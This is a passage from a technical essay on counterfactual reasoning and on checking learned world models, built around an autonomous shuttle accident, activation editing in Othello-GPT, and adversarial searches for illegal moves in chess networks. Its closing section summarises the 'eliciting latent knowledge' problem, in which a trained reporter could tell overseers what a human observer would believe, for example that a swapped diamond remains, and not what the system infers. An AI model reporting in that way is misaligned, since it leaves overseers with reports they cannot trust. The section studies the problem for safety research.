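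Pearl's procedure for such questions has three steps, called abduction, action and prediction. Abduction infers the hidden conditions from what happened. The shuttle covered 6 m before it began to brake, which left 14 m. From the drop in speed over those 14 m, the investigator can work out the braking rate:

a = (12² − 6.8²) / (2 × 14) ≈ 3.5 m/s²

The road must have been wet. The action step changes the speed from 12 to 10 m/s and leaves the rest alone, including the wet road. The prediction step runs the scene again:

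stopping distance = 10 × 0.5 + 10²/(2 × 3.5) = 5 + 14.3 = 19.3 m

At 10 m/s the shuttle would have stopped, with 0.7 m to spare.

The 2023 paper *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* shows that without abduction the procedure answers an interventional question, and without the action it answers one about association. At 11 m/s, the shuttle would need 17.6 m to stop on the usual dry road and 22.8 m on the wet road. An investigator who skipped abduction would use the dry-road distance and wrongly conclude that driving 1 m/s slower would have prevented the accident.

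Abduction does not always give a single answer. If the log had not recorded when the brakes engaged, a reaction time of 0.8 s and a braking rate of 4.7 m/s² would explain the impact equally well. The investigator would then have to run both versions. Here both give the same answer, because with the slower reaction and better grip the shuttle would have needed 18.6 m to stop from 10 m/s.

### The same luck in both runs

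If a simulator includes chance, its random draws are among the hidden conditions, and the changed run has to reuse them. Modellers usually start both runs from the same seed so that both get the same sequence of random numbers, but this can fail if the change alters how many numbers the program uses.

Suppose the shuttle simulator draws a random number for each pedestrian, who steps out if it is below 0.1. The sequence begins 0.62, 0.08, 0.91, so the second pedestrian steps out and is hit. An engineer then adds a brake assistant with a random delay, and the program draws a number for that delay just before the second pedestrian's turn. The delay now uses 0.08 and the pedestrian gets 0.91, so the collision disappears because the pedestrian stays on the kerb, not because of the brakes.

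Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, describe the same fault in epidemic models, using a placebo vaccine as their example. The placebo protects no one, but the program still draws a random number to check whether it worked. This shifts all later draws, so people's incubation periods, recovery times and contacts change too. Their remedy ties every random number to the event that uses it:

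Uₑ = g(seed, identifier of event e)

The second pedestrian's decision then gets the same number in every run, no matter what the program computed beforehand. If adding the placebo changes the results, the simulator is mixing up its draws, although unchanged results do not prove that it never does.

Mismatched draws can even reverse the apparent effect of a change. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, note that a purely beneficial vaccine can appear to increase disease. The variance of the difference between two outcomes X and Y is

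var(X − Y) = var(X) + var(Y) − 2 cov(X, Y)

Matched draws make the two outcomes rise and fall together, which reduces the noise in their difference. In some of their applications, Klein and colleagues needed less than a tenth as many runs for the same precision.

### Putting the question to a network

A driving network has no input for "the same scene, but faster". Researchers can instead make an activation edit. They run the network on the real history up to some layer, change the activations to represent a different state, and then run the remaining layers.

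The first edits of this kind on Othello-GPT used the nonlinear probe. Li and colleagues chose a board B′ that differed from the real one in a single disc, then adjusted the activations x until the probe p read B′:

x′ ← x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

L measures how far the probe's reading is from B′, and α is the step size. They edited the latest move's activations at one layer and again at every later layer, because those layers also take in information from earlier moves, which still reflects the old board.

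After Nanda and colleagues found that the board was linear in terms of "mine" and "yours", a single addition was enough:

x′ ← x + α d

Here d is the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on the square in question. The test compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, using as many predictions as there were legal moves. Across 1,000 cases, the unedited network averaged 2.72 errors when one disc's colour was flipped. Li and colleagues' method reduced this to 0.12, and adding d reduced it to 0.10. When one disc was erased, adding d reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

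These results left open whether edits work for networks in general or whether Othello is a favourable case. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (Brodjian, Hobley and Perona, 2026) tested this with three editors. Here z denotes the activations, s* the desired state and f a probe. The linear probe is f(z) = Wz + b.

Pseudoinverse injection: z* = z + α W⁺(s* − f(z))

Gradient steering: z ← z − η ∇L(f(z), s*)

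Inverse map: z* = g(s*)

When α = 1, pseudoinverse injection makes the smallest change to the activations that moves the linear probe's reading to the target. For example, suppose a network has only two activations, 3 and 4, and the probe computes the gap as 4 times the first plus 2 times the second. The probe then reads 20 m, and the pseudoinverse of its weights, W⁺, is (0.2, 0.1). To reduce the gap by 10 m, the editor multiplies W⁺ by −10 and adds the result to the activations, which lowers the first by 2 and the second by 1. The activations become 1 and 3, and the probe reads 10 m.

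Gradient steering, which is close to Li and colleagues' method, takes 100 small steps of size η using the nonlinear probe and repeats them at every later layer.

The inverse map predicts activations from the simulator's state, whereas a probe predicts the state from activations. Brodjian and colleagues trained a small network, g, to do this, using about 1.2 million pairs. To make an edit, they overwrite the activations at one layer with g(s*). They did not train any of the editors on the outputs an edit should produce, so a successful edit is evidence about the network being edited and not just about the editor's training.

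The editing methods differ in what they keep of the original case, which matters for abduction. Pseudoinverse injection leaves most of the activations as they were, so whatever the network had inferred about hidden conditions, such as a slippery road, may survive the edit. The inverse map replaces all the activations at that point with values computed from s* alone. If s* does not include the road's grip, the only remaining trace of it is in the activations for earlier moments, which the later layers can still read. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) requires well-calibrated abduction, because without it a supposed counterfactual is only "conditional generation with causal language attached".

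### The same network in different worlds

Brodjian and colleagues trained the same kind of transformer, with eight blocks and about 25 million parameters, on several environments. Since the architecture and the method of analysis stayed fixed, differences in the results should come mainly from the environments. Each environment had a simulator, so they could make the same change in the network and the simulator and compare their next outputs.

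Four of the environments are versions of Othello. The first is the standard game. The second lets a player place a disc next to any disc of their own colour, the third keeps the standard placement rule but never flips discs, and the fourth makes both changes. Each edit changes the colour of one disc after 20 moves.

Their other environment, Rayworld, is closer to video. Two discs move at constant speed across a flat area, and an observer at one edge casts 128 rays into it. A frame is a row of 128 brightness values, one for the nearest disc on each ray. The observer can only infer distance from how many rays a disc covers and which disc hides the other. The simulator's state has eight numbers, the position and velocity of each disc in two dimensions. Each edit moves one disc to a random new place.

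An edit might achieve the intended change but spoil the rest of the output, so Brodjian and colleagues use two measures. The Edit Index covers only the parts of the output that should change. If d₁ is the distance from the network's edited prediction to the simulator's edited output, and d₀ is its distance to the simulator's original output, then

Edit Index = (d₀ − d₁) / (d₀ + d₁)

It runs from −1, when the prediction still matches the original world, to +1, when it matches the edited one. Edit Fidelity covers the whole output:

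Edit Fidelity = 1 − (error after the edit) / (error without the edit)

Both errors are distances from the simulator's edited output. A fidelity of 1 means a perfect match, 0 means the edit did not help, and a negative value means it made the match worse. Brodjian and colleagues count an edit as successful if the index is at least +0.4 and the fidelity is at least 0.25.

The table gives the index and fidelity for a selection of environments. The probe score is for a linear probe. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than a guess that ignores the network.

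| Environment | Probe score | Pseudoinverse injection | Gradient steering | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, standard rules | 0.975 | +0.82 / 0.70 | +0.83 / 0.72 | +0.81 / 0.62 |
| Othello, adjacent placement, flips | 0.947 | +0.35 / 0.17 | −0.06 / 0.21 | +0.66 / 0.49 |
| Othello, adjacent placement, no flips | 0.988 | −0.23 / 0.19 | −0.96 / −0.01 | −0.03 / 0.26 |
| Othello, standard placement, no flips | 1.000 | −0.95 / 0.00 | −0.97 / −0.01 | −0.93 / −0.01 |
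| Rayworld, 128 rays | 0.872 | −0.10 / 0.04 | −0.16 / 0.04 | +0.59 / 0.66 |
| Rayworld, 8 rays | 0.886 | +0.21 / 0.00 | −0.07 / 0.12 | +0.71 / 0.73 |
| Rayworld, 5 rays, positions as categories | 0.926 | +0.51 / 0.30 | +0.60 / 0.54 | +0.91 / 0.75 |

All three editors succeed on standard Othello, which confirms the earlier work. They all fail on the version with standard placement and no flips, although the probe reads its board perfectly. In that version, every match fills the same checkerboard in a different order, so the square alone determines a disc's colour. A probe on an untrained network also scores 1.000. The training games never contain a disc of the wrong colour for its square, so the network cannot learn from them what such a disc would do.

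That failure is perhaps unsurprising, but no editor fitted on all moves of the game succeeds in the version with adjacent placement and no flips either. This failure is harder to dismiss, because the colours in that version do affect which moves are legal, and the probe score is higher than for standard Othello. When Brodjian and colleagues fitted the inverse map only on positions after move 20, it reached an index of +0.88 at that move in one test. Testing only at move 20 would not have revealed that the same map scored −0.27 at move 21, when the other player is about to move, and +0.73 at move 22.

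In Rayworld, edits based on probes fail whenever the target is a position in ordinary coordinates. With pseudoinverse injection at α = 1, the probe outputs exactly the new position, but the predicted frame barely changes. The probe that produced an edit therefore can't be used to check whether the edit worked. The inverse map succeeds in the same network, so some activations do make the network predict the disc in the new place, but editing along the probe's directions does not produce them.

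Brodjian and colleagues compared layers to find out why. In standard Othello, the network seems to work out the board from the moves by about its middle layers, then compute the legal moves from the board. The inverse map works only when they write the board in at this bottleneck, after the fourth or fifth block. The Rayworld network has no such bottleneck. It appears to shift its recent frames and gradually refine a picture of the next one, without forming a map of where the discs are. If so, the inverse map works there by writing in a partly refined picture of the next frame.

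Two other results fit this explanation. When Brodjian and colleagues grouped positions that look the same to the observer and used those groups as the target, probe-based edits improved, and with only five rays they succeeded. They also wrote in the activations that the network produces when given the edited world's whole history, which reached an index of +0.91 with 128 rays, well above the inverse map's +0.59. Rendering that history requires a simulator, so this method is useful for studying the network but doesn't remove the need to build a simulator.

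### Why a network may not keep the whole state

To explain the differences, Brodjian and colleagues turn to computational mechanics, a theory of how much about the past a predictor has to keep. A causal state is the smallest summary of the past that still allows the best possible prediction of the future. Two histories x and x′ belong to the same causal state if

P(o | x, u) = P(o | x′, u) for every u

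where o stands for the future observations and u for future inputs that the network does not predict, such as where a camera will point. Two Othello games that reach the same board with the same player to move have the same possible futures, so they share a causal state, whatever the order of their moves.

A simulator's state is always enough to predict what the simulator will show, but it may contain more than a predictor needs. Suppose two shuttles drive past the same buildings, and the wheels of one have just slipped. If neither shuttle will ever brake, the next minute looks the same for both, and a network trained to predict it doesn't need to store the slip. If either might brake, the two histories have different futures, and the network has to distinguish them.

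The hypothesis is that Othello's flipping rule leaves few summaries of the game simpler than the board, so learning to predict well pushes the network to represent the board. In Rayworld, by contrast, each frame already shows most of the information needed to predict the next one. Greater scale would not necessarily help, because each network in this study already closes at least 99% of the gap between a trivial guess and the best possible prediction.

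The theory also suggests a remedy, which is to train the network to prepare for inputs it has not yet received. Brodjian and colleagues retrained Rayworld networks on frames from changing viewpoints. The network had to process each frame before receiving the next viewpoint, then draw the next frame from a single stored state. With eight rays, the Edit Index rose from +0.21 to +0.55 for pseudoinverse injection and from −0.07 to +0.42 for gradient steering, so both methods now count as successes. With 128 rays, the gains were smaller, to +0.20 and +0.14, and both methods still failed.

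A control supports this explanation. When the network had access to the whole history after receiving the viewpoint, it no longer needed a state that served every viewpoint, and the indices fell to −0.79 and −0.61. In another version, five fixed observers watched the discs at once. This made the positions easier to decode but no easier to edit, since the network's state never had to serve an unknown view.

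This remedy changes how a network is trained, so it is of little use to someone assessing a finished one. But it suggests that a driving network that has learned to predict the results of many possible actions is more likely to hold a state that an engineer can set than one that only predicts the next camera image on ordinary drives. Nobody has shown this for a real driving network, and Brodjian and colleagues tested only one architecture at one depth.

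### Edits that last more than one step

The Edit Index measures only the next prediction. A safety engineer who asks what would happen at a lower speed needs a prediction of the whole braking manoeuvre, which might take 30 or more simulation steps.

A transformer makes this difficult because it rereads its history at every step. On standard Rayworld, in a set of 32 cases, a single edit with the inverse map gave an index of +0.61 on the next frame and −0.63 one frame later. By then, the network's history contained one frame with the disc in its new place and many with it on its old path, and its predictions returned to the old path.

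Brodjian and colleagues made an edit persist through 15-step rollouts by also changing the earlier frames. They calculated where the moved disc would have been in each frame, wrote these states into the network one at a time with the inverse map, and used the network's predictions as the new history. This requires simulating the world backwards in time, which is easy for discs that move in straight lines and much harder for traffic. The rewritten frames also drift away from the true ones, so errors may build up over longer runs.

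Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, found edits to objects' velocities that last through a rollout. They fitted these edits to the differences between the network's activations in factual and counterfactual versions of the same training scenes. Producing such pairs requires a simulator or something equivalent, and the resulting edits are specific to one saved version of the model.

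### Are a simulator's answers true of the world?

The simulator determines which edits count as correct in these experiments, so one might object that its counterfactuals are true only of the simulator. Pearl writes that every structural equation model determines the truth value of every counterfactual sentence. A model does this even if its equations are wrong.

Track tests can reveal a wrong braking rate, but some errors can go undetected no matter how many tests are run. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) gives a simple example with two models. Let U be a random number between 0 and 1 that stands for the hidden conditions of an event. In both models, the outcome is U if the driver takes action a. If the driver takes action a′, the outcome is U in the first model and 1 − U in the second. Both models spread the outcomes evenly between 0 and 1 for either action, so no series of tests that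 tries one action per event can tell them apart. Yet for an event that ended at 0.9 under a, the first model predicts that a′ would have led to 0.9, and the second predicts 0.1. *Counterfactual World Models* proves that a learned world model has the same problem when it learns only from what happened, however much data and capacity it has.

So the objection is correct that successful predictions do not validate counterfactuals, which also depend on an assumption about how hidden conditions combine with the action. In the shuttle simulator, this assumption is that the wet road lowers the braking rate to 3.5 m/s² at 10 m/s just as it does at 12 m/s. Engineers can find the assumption in the program, measure braking at both speeds on one wet track, and argue about whether the measurements apply to the accident. Bareinboim and colleagues accept that where a science has worked out the mechanisms,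 as Newtonian physics has, simulating them can give causal answers. This applies fairly well to the brakes, but not to the pedestrian, who might have walked differently in front of a slower shuttle.

A learned world-model module can use a similar assumption. If μ is the module's average prediction for an action, *Counterfactual World Models* estimates what the alternative action a′ would have led to from the observed outcome of a:

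outcome under a′ ≈ observed outcome + μ(a′) − μ(a)

The observed outcome already includes the effect of the hidden conditions, and the module supplies the effect of changing the action. This method is exact if the hidden conditions shift the outcome by the same amount whatever the action, and nearly exact over short time steps if the action and the disturbance act as separate forces. On four simulated physical systems, it raised the share of variance explained in the true counterfactuals from 38–46% to 86–96%, without retraining.

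The shuttle's accident violates the assumption. Suppose a module has learned that the stopping distance on a dry road is 20.4 m at 12 m/s and 15 m at 10 m/s, a difference of 5.4 m. On the wet road, the shuttle would have needed 26.6 m at 12 m/s. Subtracting 5.4 m gives 21.2 m at 10 m/s, which implies a collision, but the shuttle would actually have stopped in time, after 19.3 m. The formula fails because driving more slowly shortens the stopping distance more on a slippery road than on a dry one.

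How much this matters depends on the use. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) uses counterfactual predictions to train agents to distinguish the effects of their actions from luck. Several causal models may fit the same environment, and using any one of them does not bias the training. An accident investigator can't use just any model that fits, because two models that fit the records equally well may give different answers about whether a lower speed would have saved the pedestrian.

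The objection is more serious for an edited network than for a simulator. The network's answer also depends on an assumption about how hidden conditions combine with the action, but nobody wrote that assumption down, so an engineer has to infer it from experiments on the network. The engineer also has to show that the edit put the network into the intended state. Brodjian and colleagues could measure this because they had a simulator that supplied the right answer.

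## Is it known where the model holds and where it stops?

To judge whether the shuttle would have stopped if it had been travelling at 10 m/s on a wet road, an investigator needs a model that holds for that speed and surface. The builders of a simulator chose its variables, so they can list in advance the conditions it should cover and count how many they have tested. Nobody chose the variables inside a neural network, so its coverage is harder to check this way. Experiments have found large gaps in the world models of chess networks that had excellent test scores, even where a probe recovered the board position almost perfectly.

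### Counting the cases a simulator covers

Engineers start with a list of variables, a range for each and a step size. For the shuttle and a pedestrian who stands still, the list might look like this:

| Variable | Range | Step | Number of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 4.5 to 12 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 16 |
| Braking rate | 2.5 to 6 m/s² | 0.5 m/s² | 8 |
| Distance to the pedestrian | 12.5 to 60 m | 2.5 m | 20 |
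| Reaction time | 0.4 to 0.8 s | 0.1 s | 5 |

16 × 8 × 20 × 5 = 12,800 cases

If a grid of test conditions has about 12,000 combinations, a simulator that takes a hundredth of a second per case can run them all in about two minutes. The engineers can then report that they have tested every combination on the grid.

Detailed simulators are much slower, so engineers may have to do fewer runs. A common target is to include every pair of values in at least one run. The 16 speeds and 20 distances form 320 pairs, and each run contains only one of them, so this takes at least 320 runs, a fortieth of the grid. These runs can miss a fault that occurs only when three particular values are combined.

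Another measure is the share of reachable states that the tests have visited. Legal play reaches only 5,478 of the 19,683 ways to fill a tic-tac-toe board with crosses, noughts and blanks, and a program can list and check all 5,478. For a continuous system like the shuttle, engineers divide the states into cells and record which cells the test runs pass through. If no run brought the shuttle within 2 m of a pedestrian at high speed, the runs provide no evidence about what the simulator does in that situation.

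Testing every point on a grid still leaves the values between those points untested. Suppose a software fault adds 0.5 s to the shuttle's reaction time whenever a pedestrian first appears between 21 and 22 m away. At 11 m/s, with a normal reaction time of 0.5 s and a braking rate of 5 m/s², the shuttle needs 17.6 m to stop, so it passes the tests at 20 m and 22.5 m. But it would hit a pedestrian who first appears at 21.5 m, because the fault would increase its stopping distance to 23.1 m.

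Engineers who can read the rules can sometimes close such gaps by reasoning from them. In the simple braking model, if the shuttle stops in the worst corner of a grid cell, it stops everywhere in that cell. This reasoning fails for the faulty software, whose reaction time jumps at 21 m, but an engineer can see that jump in the code.

The count also leaves out any variable that is not on the list. In all 12,800 cases the pedestrian stands still. At 10 m/s, with the usual reaction time and brakes, the shuttle takes 2.5 s and 15 m to stop. A pedestrian walking towards it at 1.5 m/s covers 3.75 m in that time, so the shuttle needs 18.75 m. If the pedestrian steps out 17.5 m ahead, the shuttle would hit them, but the grid records a safe stop and the coverage is still 100%. Missing variables are a common reason why simulators mispredict the real world, but a reviewer can at least see from this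 list that pedestrian speed is missing.

### From simulated cases to validated ones

Running a case in the simulator does not show that the real shuttle would behave the same way. Suppose the engineers' track tests covered speeds from 6 to 12 m/s, braking rates from 3 to 6 m/s², distances from 15 to 40 m and reaction times from 0.4 to 0.6 s. The part of the grid inside all four ranges has

13 × 7 × 11 × 3 = 3,003 cases

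The tested conditions include 23% of the grid, although the tests covered more than half of the values of every variable. The other 9,797 results rely on the braking model in conditions where no one has checked it.

A reviewer can do this calculation because the European Commission requires manufacturers to list the validation scenarios with the limits of their parameters. Manufacturers must also try to separate uncertainty due to chance, which more knowledge can't reduce, from uncertainty due to not knowing how the world works. They can estimate the error in the model's structure by comparing different modelling approaches where possible. If two reasonable brake models predict the same stopping distance at 12 m/s but differ by 4 m at 4.5 m/s on a slippery road, the engineers know to test the second case next.

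### The network's domain and the probe's domain

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of research on the safety of learned models, that a physics simulator may come with explicit assumptions about where it is valid, whereas a learned simulator depends on assumptions about its data and how well it generalises.

The domain of a representation inside the shuttle's driving network is likewise implicit in the training data. The developers can search their recordings and may find, for example, that the shuttle never met a pedestrian while driving on a wet road at more than 10 m/s. The network may still work there by generalising from dry roads, and it may fail even in cases similar to those in the recordings. The recordings also differ in many ways that nobody has listed. If all the wet roads were filmed at night, the network may have learned something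 about wet roads that holds only in the dark.

The probe has its own domain, set by the labelled cases on which the engineers fitted it. A linear probe returns a number for any activations, including ones outside that domain. The two-activation probe from the earlier example gives 20 m for activations of 3 and 4, but also for −10 and 30, even if the network never produced anything like them while the engineers were collecting labels. Accuracy can fall sharply outside the domain. Barenholtz's probes for the positions of cities did worse than guessing the average when tested on cities from a continent left out of their training.

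Engineers can add a check that raises an alarm when the activations are far from those in the labelled set. The check can miss errors, because a network that gets a scene wrong may still produce activations close to those in the set.

A reading can support a prediction only where both the network and the probe work. If each works in 90% of the grid, both work in between 80% and 90% of it, depending on how much their failures overlap. Someone has to test the two together to find out where both work.

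### Searching for illegal chess moves

Chess is a good place to look for the limits of a network's world model because its rules are known exactly. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, tested whether networks trained on lists of chess moves are sound, which means that they never choose an illegal continuation. Let s be a sequence of legal moves, W(s) the set of moves that the rules allow next, and m(s) the move that the network chooses. The network is sound if

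m(s) ∈ W(s) for every legal sequence s after which the game can continue

Because the definition covers every legal sequence, one counterexample is enough to show that a network is not sound. A sound network does not have to be able to produce every legal move, as long as the moves it does produce are legal. Balogh and Jelasity aim for this weaker property because of two results in learning theory. E. Mark Gold showed in 1967 that no method can learn exactly which sequences are valid from valid examples alone, even for some very simple languages. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan showed in 2024 that learning to generate only valid sequences is possible in theory.

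Soundness is a minimum for a safety case. A traffic model that always predicts that the pedestrian will stand still is sound, because a pedestrian can always stand still, but it leaves out the futures that matter, such as those where the pedestrian steps into the road. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore ask for a world model that allows too many futures rather than too few.

Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 networks with the architecture of GPT-2, an early language model, each with 86 million parameters. They used six sets of chess games and four training methods. Three sets contained random legal games (500,000, 2 million and 10 million). The others contained 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games by the chess program Stockfish against other programs, and 16 million human games from the website Lichess. Some networks learned to predict the next move, and others to spread their probability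 evenly over all legal moves. Half of each kind also trained jointly with a probe for the board.

The usual measure of these networks is how often they choose legal moves. On 10,000 unseen games, those trained on the three largest sets did so 99.75% to 99.98% of the time. For those trained on the two sets of 500,000 games, the rate was 94.65% to 96.71%.

Then Balogh and Jelasity searched for failures. The network played Black from 1,000 different openings taken from its training games. At each of White's turns, they considered every legal move, checked how much probability the network would put on its most likely illegal reply, and played the move that made this probability highest. The network failed if its top choice broke the rules, which includes ending a game that was not over.

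The table gives results for four of the networks trained to predict the next move. The figure for Lichess under the search is derived from the reported increase after unfamiliar openings.

| Training games | Legal moves on unseen games | Games with a failure, random opponent | Games with a failure, search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 500,000 | 96.3% | 95.4% | 99.6% |
| Random, 2 million | 99.1% | 85.4% | 99.9% |
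| Random, 10 million | 99.86% | 67.3% | 97.2% |
| Lichess, 16 million | 99.85% | 10.7% | about 39% |
| Lichess, after 60 random opening moves | not measured | 49.5% | 86.4% |

With an error rate of 0.14% per move, a network that made 50 moves per game would choose an illegal one in about 7% of games if the errors were spread at random. But the search made the network trained on 10 million random games choose an illegal move in 44.5% of games and wrongly end the game in another 50.2%. The errors are therefore concentrated in certain positions, and the search can find them. The network also reaches such positions without an opponent. It broke a rule in 26% of games when it played both sides.

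The network trained on human games looks much safer, failing in about 39% of games. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that familiar openings were the reason. A network trained on human games learns to prefer good moves as well as legal ones, which keeps the game close to those it has seen. They therefore started new games with random legal moves. After 20 such moves, 10 by each player, the search caused a failure in 67% of games, and after 60 in 86%. Even a random opponent now caused a failure in half of the games.

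Game length also limited where many of the networks worked. No training game was longer than 150 moves, and many networks suddenly became very unreliable past that length, especially those trained on large sets to predict all the legal moves. An engineer listing variables for a test of legal moves would probably leave out the move number, because the way chess pieces move does not depend on how long the game has lasted.

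The architecture may cause part of this collapse. GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each place in a sequence, so the vectors for places beyond the longest training game are never trained. Balogh and Jelasity repeated the experiment with 24 networks based on LLaMA, which encodes places differently. Some could choose legal moves beyond move 150, although failures still clustered around that length. None of the 24 was sound, and most of their errors came before move 150.

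### How far more data helps

The search exposes gaps in the model, but more training data makes them harder to find. In networks trained on random games to predict the next move, the search forced an illegal move in 84% of games when the training set had 500,000 games, 70% when it had 2 million and 45% when it had 10 million. The average length of an attacked game rose from 21 moves to 28 and then to 52. A developer who needs fewer failures therefore has good reason to collect more data, and a much larger network might do better still.

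Whether the developer can tell where the remaining failures are also matters for a safety case. The network with the highest rate of legal moves, 99.98%, was trained on Lichess games to predict every legal move. A variant of the search that adds up the probabilities of all illegal replies still defeated it in 95% of games.

Pedestrians don't search for the network's weaknesses, so its average failure rate is a reasonable measure of average risk, as long as conditions stay as they were in the test. But that rate can change sharply when conditions do. In the Lichess games with a random opponent, nobody played against the network's weaknesses, and failures still rose from 11% to 50% when the openings became unfamiliar.

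### An accurate probe on an unreliable network

Balogh and Jelasity tested whether an accurate probe of the board inside the network shows where the network can be trusted, as one might expect if that board were the network's world model. They used linear probes on the last layer to sort each of the 64 squares into 13 classes, one for each type of piece in each colour and one for an empty square.

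The clearest comparison is between networks that were trained jointly with a probe and networks that were not. For the network trained to predict moves in 10 million random games, joint training raised the probe's accuracy from 95.5% to 100.0% but did not make the network more reliable. The search defeated the network in 97.6% of games, compared with 97.2% without joint training.

Empty squares inflate the ordinary probe's 95.5% accuracy. Most squares are empty late in a game, and probes are good at recognising them. On squares that held a piece, or where the probe wrongly predicted one, accuracy was only 88.1%. A safety case that quoted 95.5% would overstate what the probe can read.

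In another test, White always played the legal move that made the probe's reading of the board as wrong as possible. The decoded board had more errors than in ordinary games, but the network trained on 10 million random games failed in only 54% of these games, compared with 67% against an opponent that played at random.

When the network chose an illegal move in these games, the move was usually also illegal on the board that the probe decoded. For the networks trained on the three largest sets, only 2% to 19% of the illegal moves would have been legal on the decoded board.

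The types of error are consistent with this. Across all the networks, the most common errors included moving a piece that could not move, for example because another piece blocked it or because the move did not get the king out of check. A network could make such errors because it represents the board incorrectly or because it misapplies the rules to a correct board. Only attempts to move from an empty square or to move an opponent's piece clearly indicate an incorrect board.

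Balogh and Jelasity also compared the gradients of the two errors with respect to the activations. Each gradient is the direction in which a small change to the activations increases that error fastest. If the choice of move depended on the board that the probe reads, the two gradients should point in similar directions. They measured the cosine distance, which is 0 for identical directions and 1 for perpendicular ones, and found averages from 0.966 to 1.000. Two random directions in these layers' 768-dimensional space would be about as close to perpendicular.

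One paper on chess networks concludes that the decoded boards have no causal role in predicting the next move in most of the models. This seems too strong for the evidence, because all the probes read the last layer, and a network may have finished using its board before then. In Othello-GPT, editing the board representation in the middle layers changes the predicted moves. The chess networks might also use a board in their middle layers, and tests on the last layer would not reveal it.

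The results establish that a probe's accuracy does not show when the network will respond correctly. If a probe on the shuttle's network estimates every gap to within half a metre, the engineers know when the activations encode the gap, but they still have to find out when the network brakes correctly for it.

### Many small rules

A hand-written chess program can also contain mistakes. But it uses the same few lines of code for a knight on any square, at move 3 or move 151, so a test of one knight move is evidence about the others. Programmers also count the sequences of moves that their program allows from the starting position (20 after one move, 400 after two and 8,902 after three) and compare the counts with published totals.

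*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin and colleagues, 2024) presents evidence that Othello-GPT computes the board with many independent rules, each limited to a small part of it. For example, if B4 and C4 are occupied when a player places a disc on A4, one rule shifts the network's reading of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule does not check whose discs are on B4 and C4, so it sometimes applies when it shouldn't, and later layers have to correct the error.

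The network finds legal moves in a similar way. Any of 1,036 patterns of discs can make a move legal. Lin and colleagues found that for 75% of these patterns, at least one neuron in layers 4 to 6 identified the pattern almost without error. They also found neurons that respond mainly to the number of moves played. This works as a rule of thumb because corner squares are rarely legal early in a game, but the move number plays no part in the rules of Othello. Lin and colleagues suggest that the network's rare illegal moves might come from unusual positions where its rules of thumb work poorly.

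Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search for such rules by training small decision trees to predict each neuron's activation from the board state and the latest move. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance.

They then switched off the neurons associated with one pattern, such as a diagonal line that makes a certain move legal. Outside the centre of the board, the network's probability for that move fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions where this pattern made the move legal, but in only 8% of positions where a different pattern did. The network therefore relies partly on different neurons to recognise the same legal move along different lines, so testing the move along a row gives only limited evidence about the diagonal.

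Neither study shows that Othello-GPT consists only of local rules. More than half of the neurons in layer 5 do not fit the small trees. Switching neurons off had a limited effect, which Singh and colleagues take as a sign that other mechanisms are at work. They cite 2025 research that identified circuits for flipping discs that are not rules of this kind. Lin and colleagues could not rule out that the network also learned a single compact algorithm.

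A commenter on their post raised a more basic doubt about the word "heuristics". A normal program for finding legal moves also runs a long series of local checks, and if a computer did them all at once, they might look like a mass of unrelated rules to someone without the source code. Another commenter pointed out that a transformer can't feed the finished board from one move back into its early layers for the next, so a collection of partial rules may be close to the best it can do.

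Coverage depends more on whether one short description generates all the rules than on what the rules are called. In a hand-written program, a loop applies the same check to every square, so the check can't differ between squares. Training has to produce each copy of the check in the network separately, and a copy that the games rarely used may be worse than the others. Othello has only 1,036 patterns, so a tester could check each one, but nobody has a list of the patterns that a driving network uses.

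### Readings where nobody knows the answer

Li and colleagues could label any Othello position because a program computed the true board. Other variables are harder to label, and people may know the right answer only in easy cases.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, use a thought experiment to describe what could go wrong. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after a sequence of actions. Another, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions, such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on situations they understand, including crude attempts to tamper with the camera, and hope it will also answer correctly when the tampering is too clever for them to notice.

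Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. Christiano and colleagues call one the direct translator. It works out from the predictor's internal state where the diamond is and puts the answer in human terms. The other, the human simulator, works out what a person who watched the video would believe. As long as people are right about every training case, both give the same answers during training. If a thief then swaps the diamond for a fake that looks real on camera, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is still there. If some training labels are wrong, the human simulator fits the data better than the direct translator because it reproduces the mistakes.

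A probe is a reporter in this sense. Suppose people label the shuttle's videos by whether there is a pedestrian near the road, and the network has learned to infer from a moving shadow that someone is standing behind a parked van. A probe trained on these labels might output what the network inferred, or it might equally output the label people would have given, which is "no pedestrian". If the same people labelled the test videos, the probe's test score can't show which of the two it learned to output.

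Christiano and colleagues do not claim this is the likely outcome. They find it plausible at first sight that the reporter would generalise honestly, because the predictor already needs a model of the situation and translating from that model may be the most natural way to answer. They reject a training strategy if they can describe any plausible case in which it fails, and they trained no network to see how often such failures happen. A linear probe is too simple to imitate a person's reasoning on its own, but it could still pick up a representation of what people would believe if the network contains one, as a network trained on human writing might well do.

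Designing a training method that excludes the human simulator has proved difficult. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers depend more on the predictor's internal state, since a reporter that only imitates a viewer would mostly ignore it. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state as a random seed to pick one of the situations that would fit the video, then answers as if that situation were real. Its answers vary with the internal state without revealing what the predictor has inferred.

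Better labels avoid part of the problem. A laser can measure the gap to a visible pedestrian more reliably than a person watching a video. A simulator records where every pedestrian is, including the one behind the van. Engineers can use it to label scenes that would fool a human observer, although the probe's domain then depends on the scenes the simulator can produce.

### Testing the network on the shuttle grid

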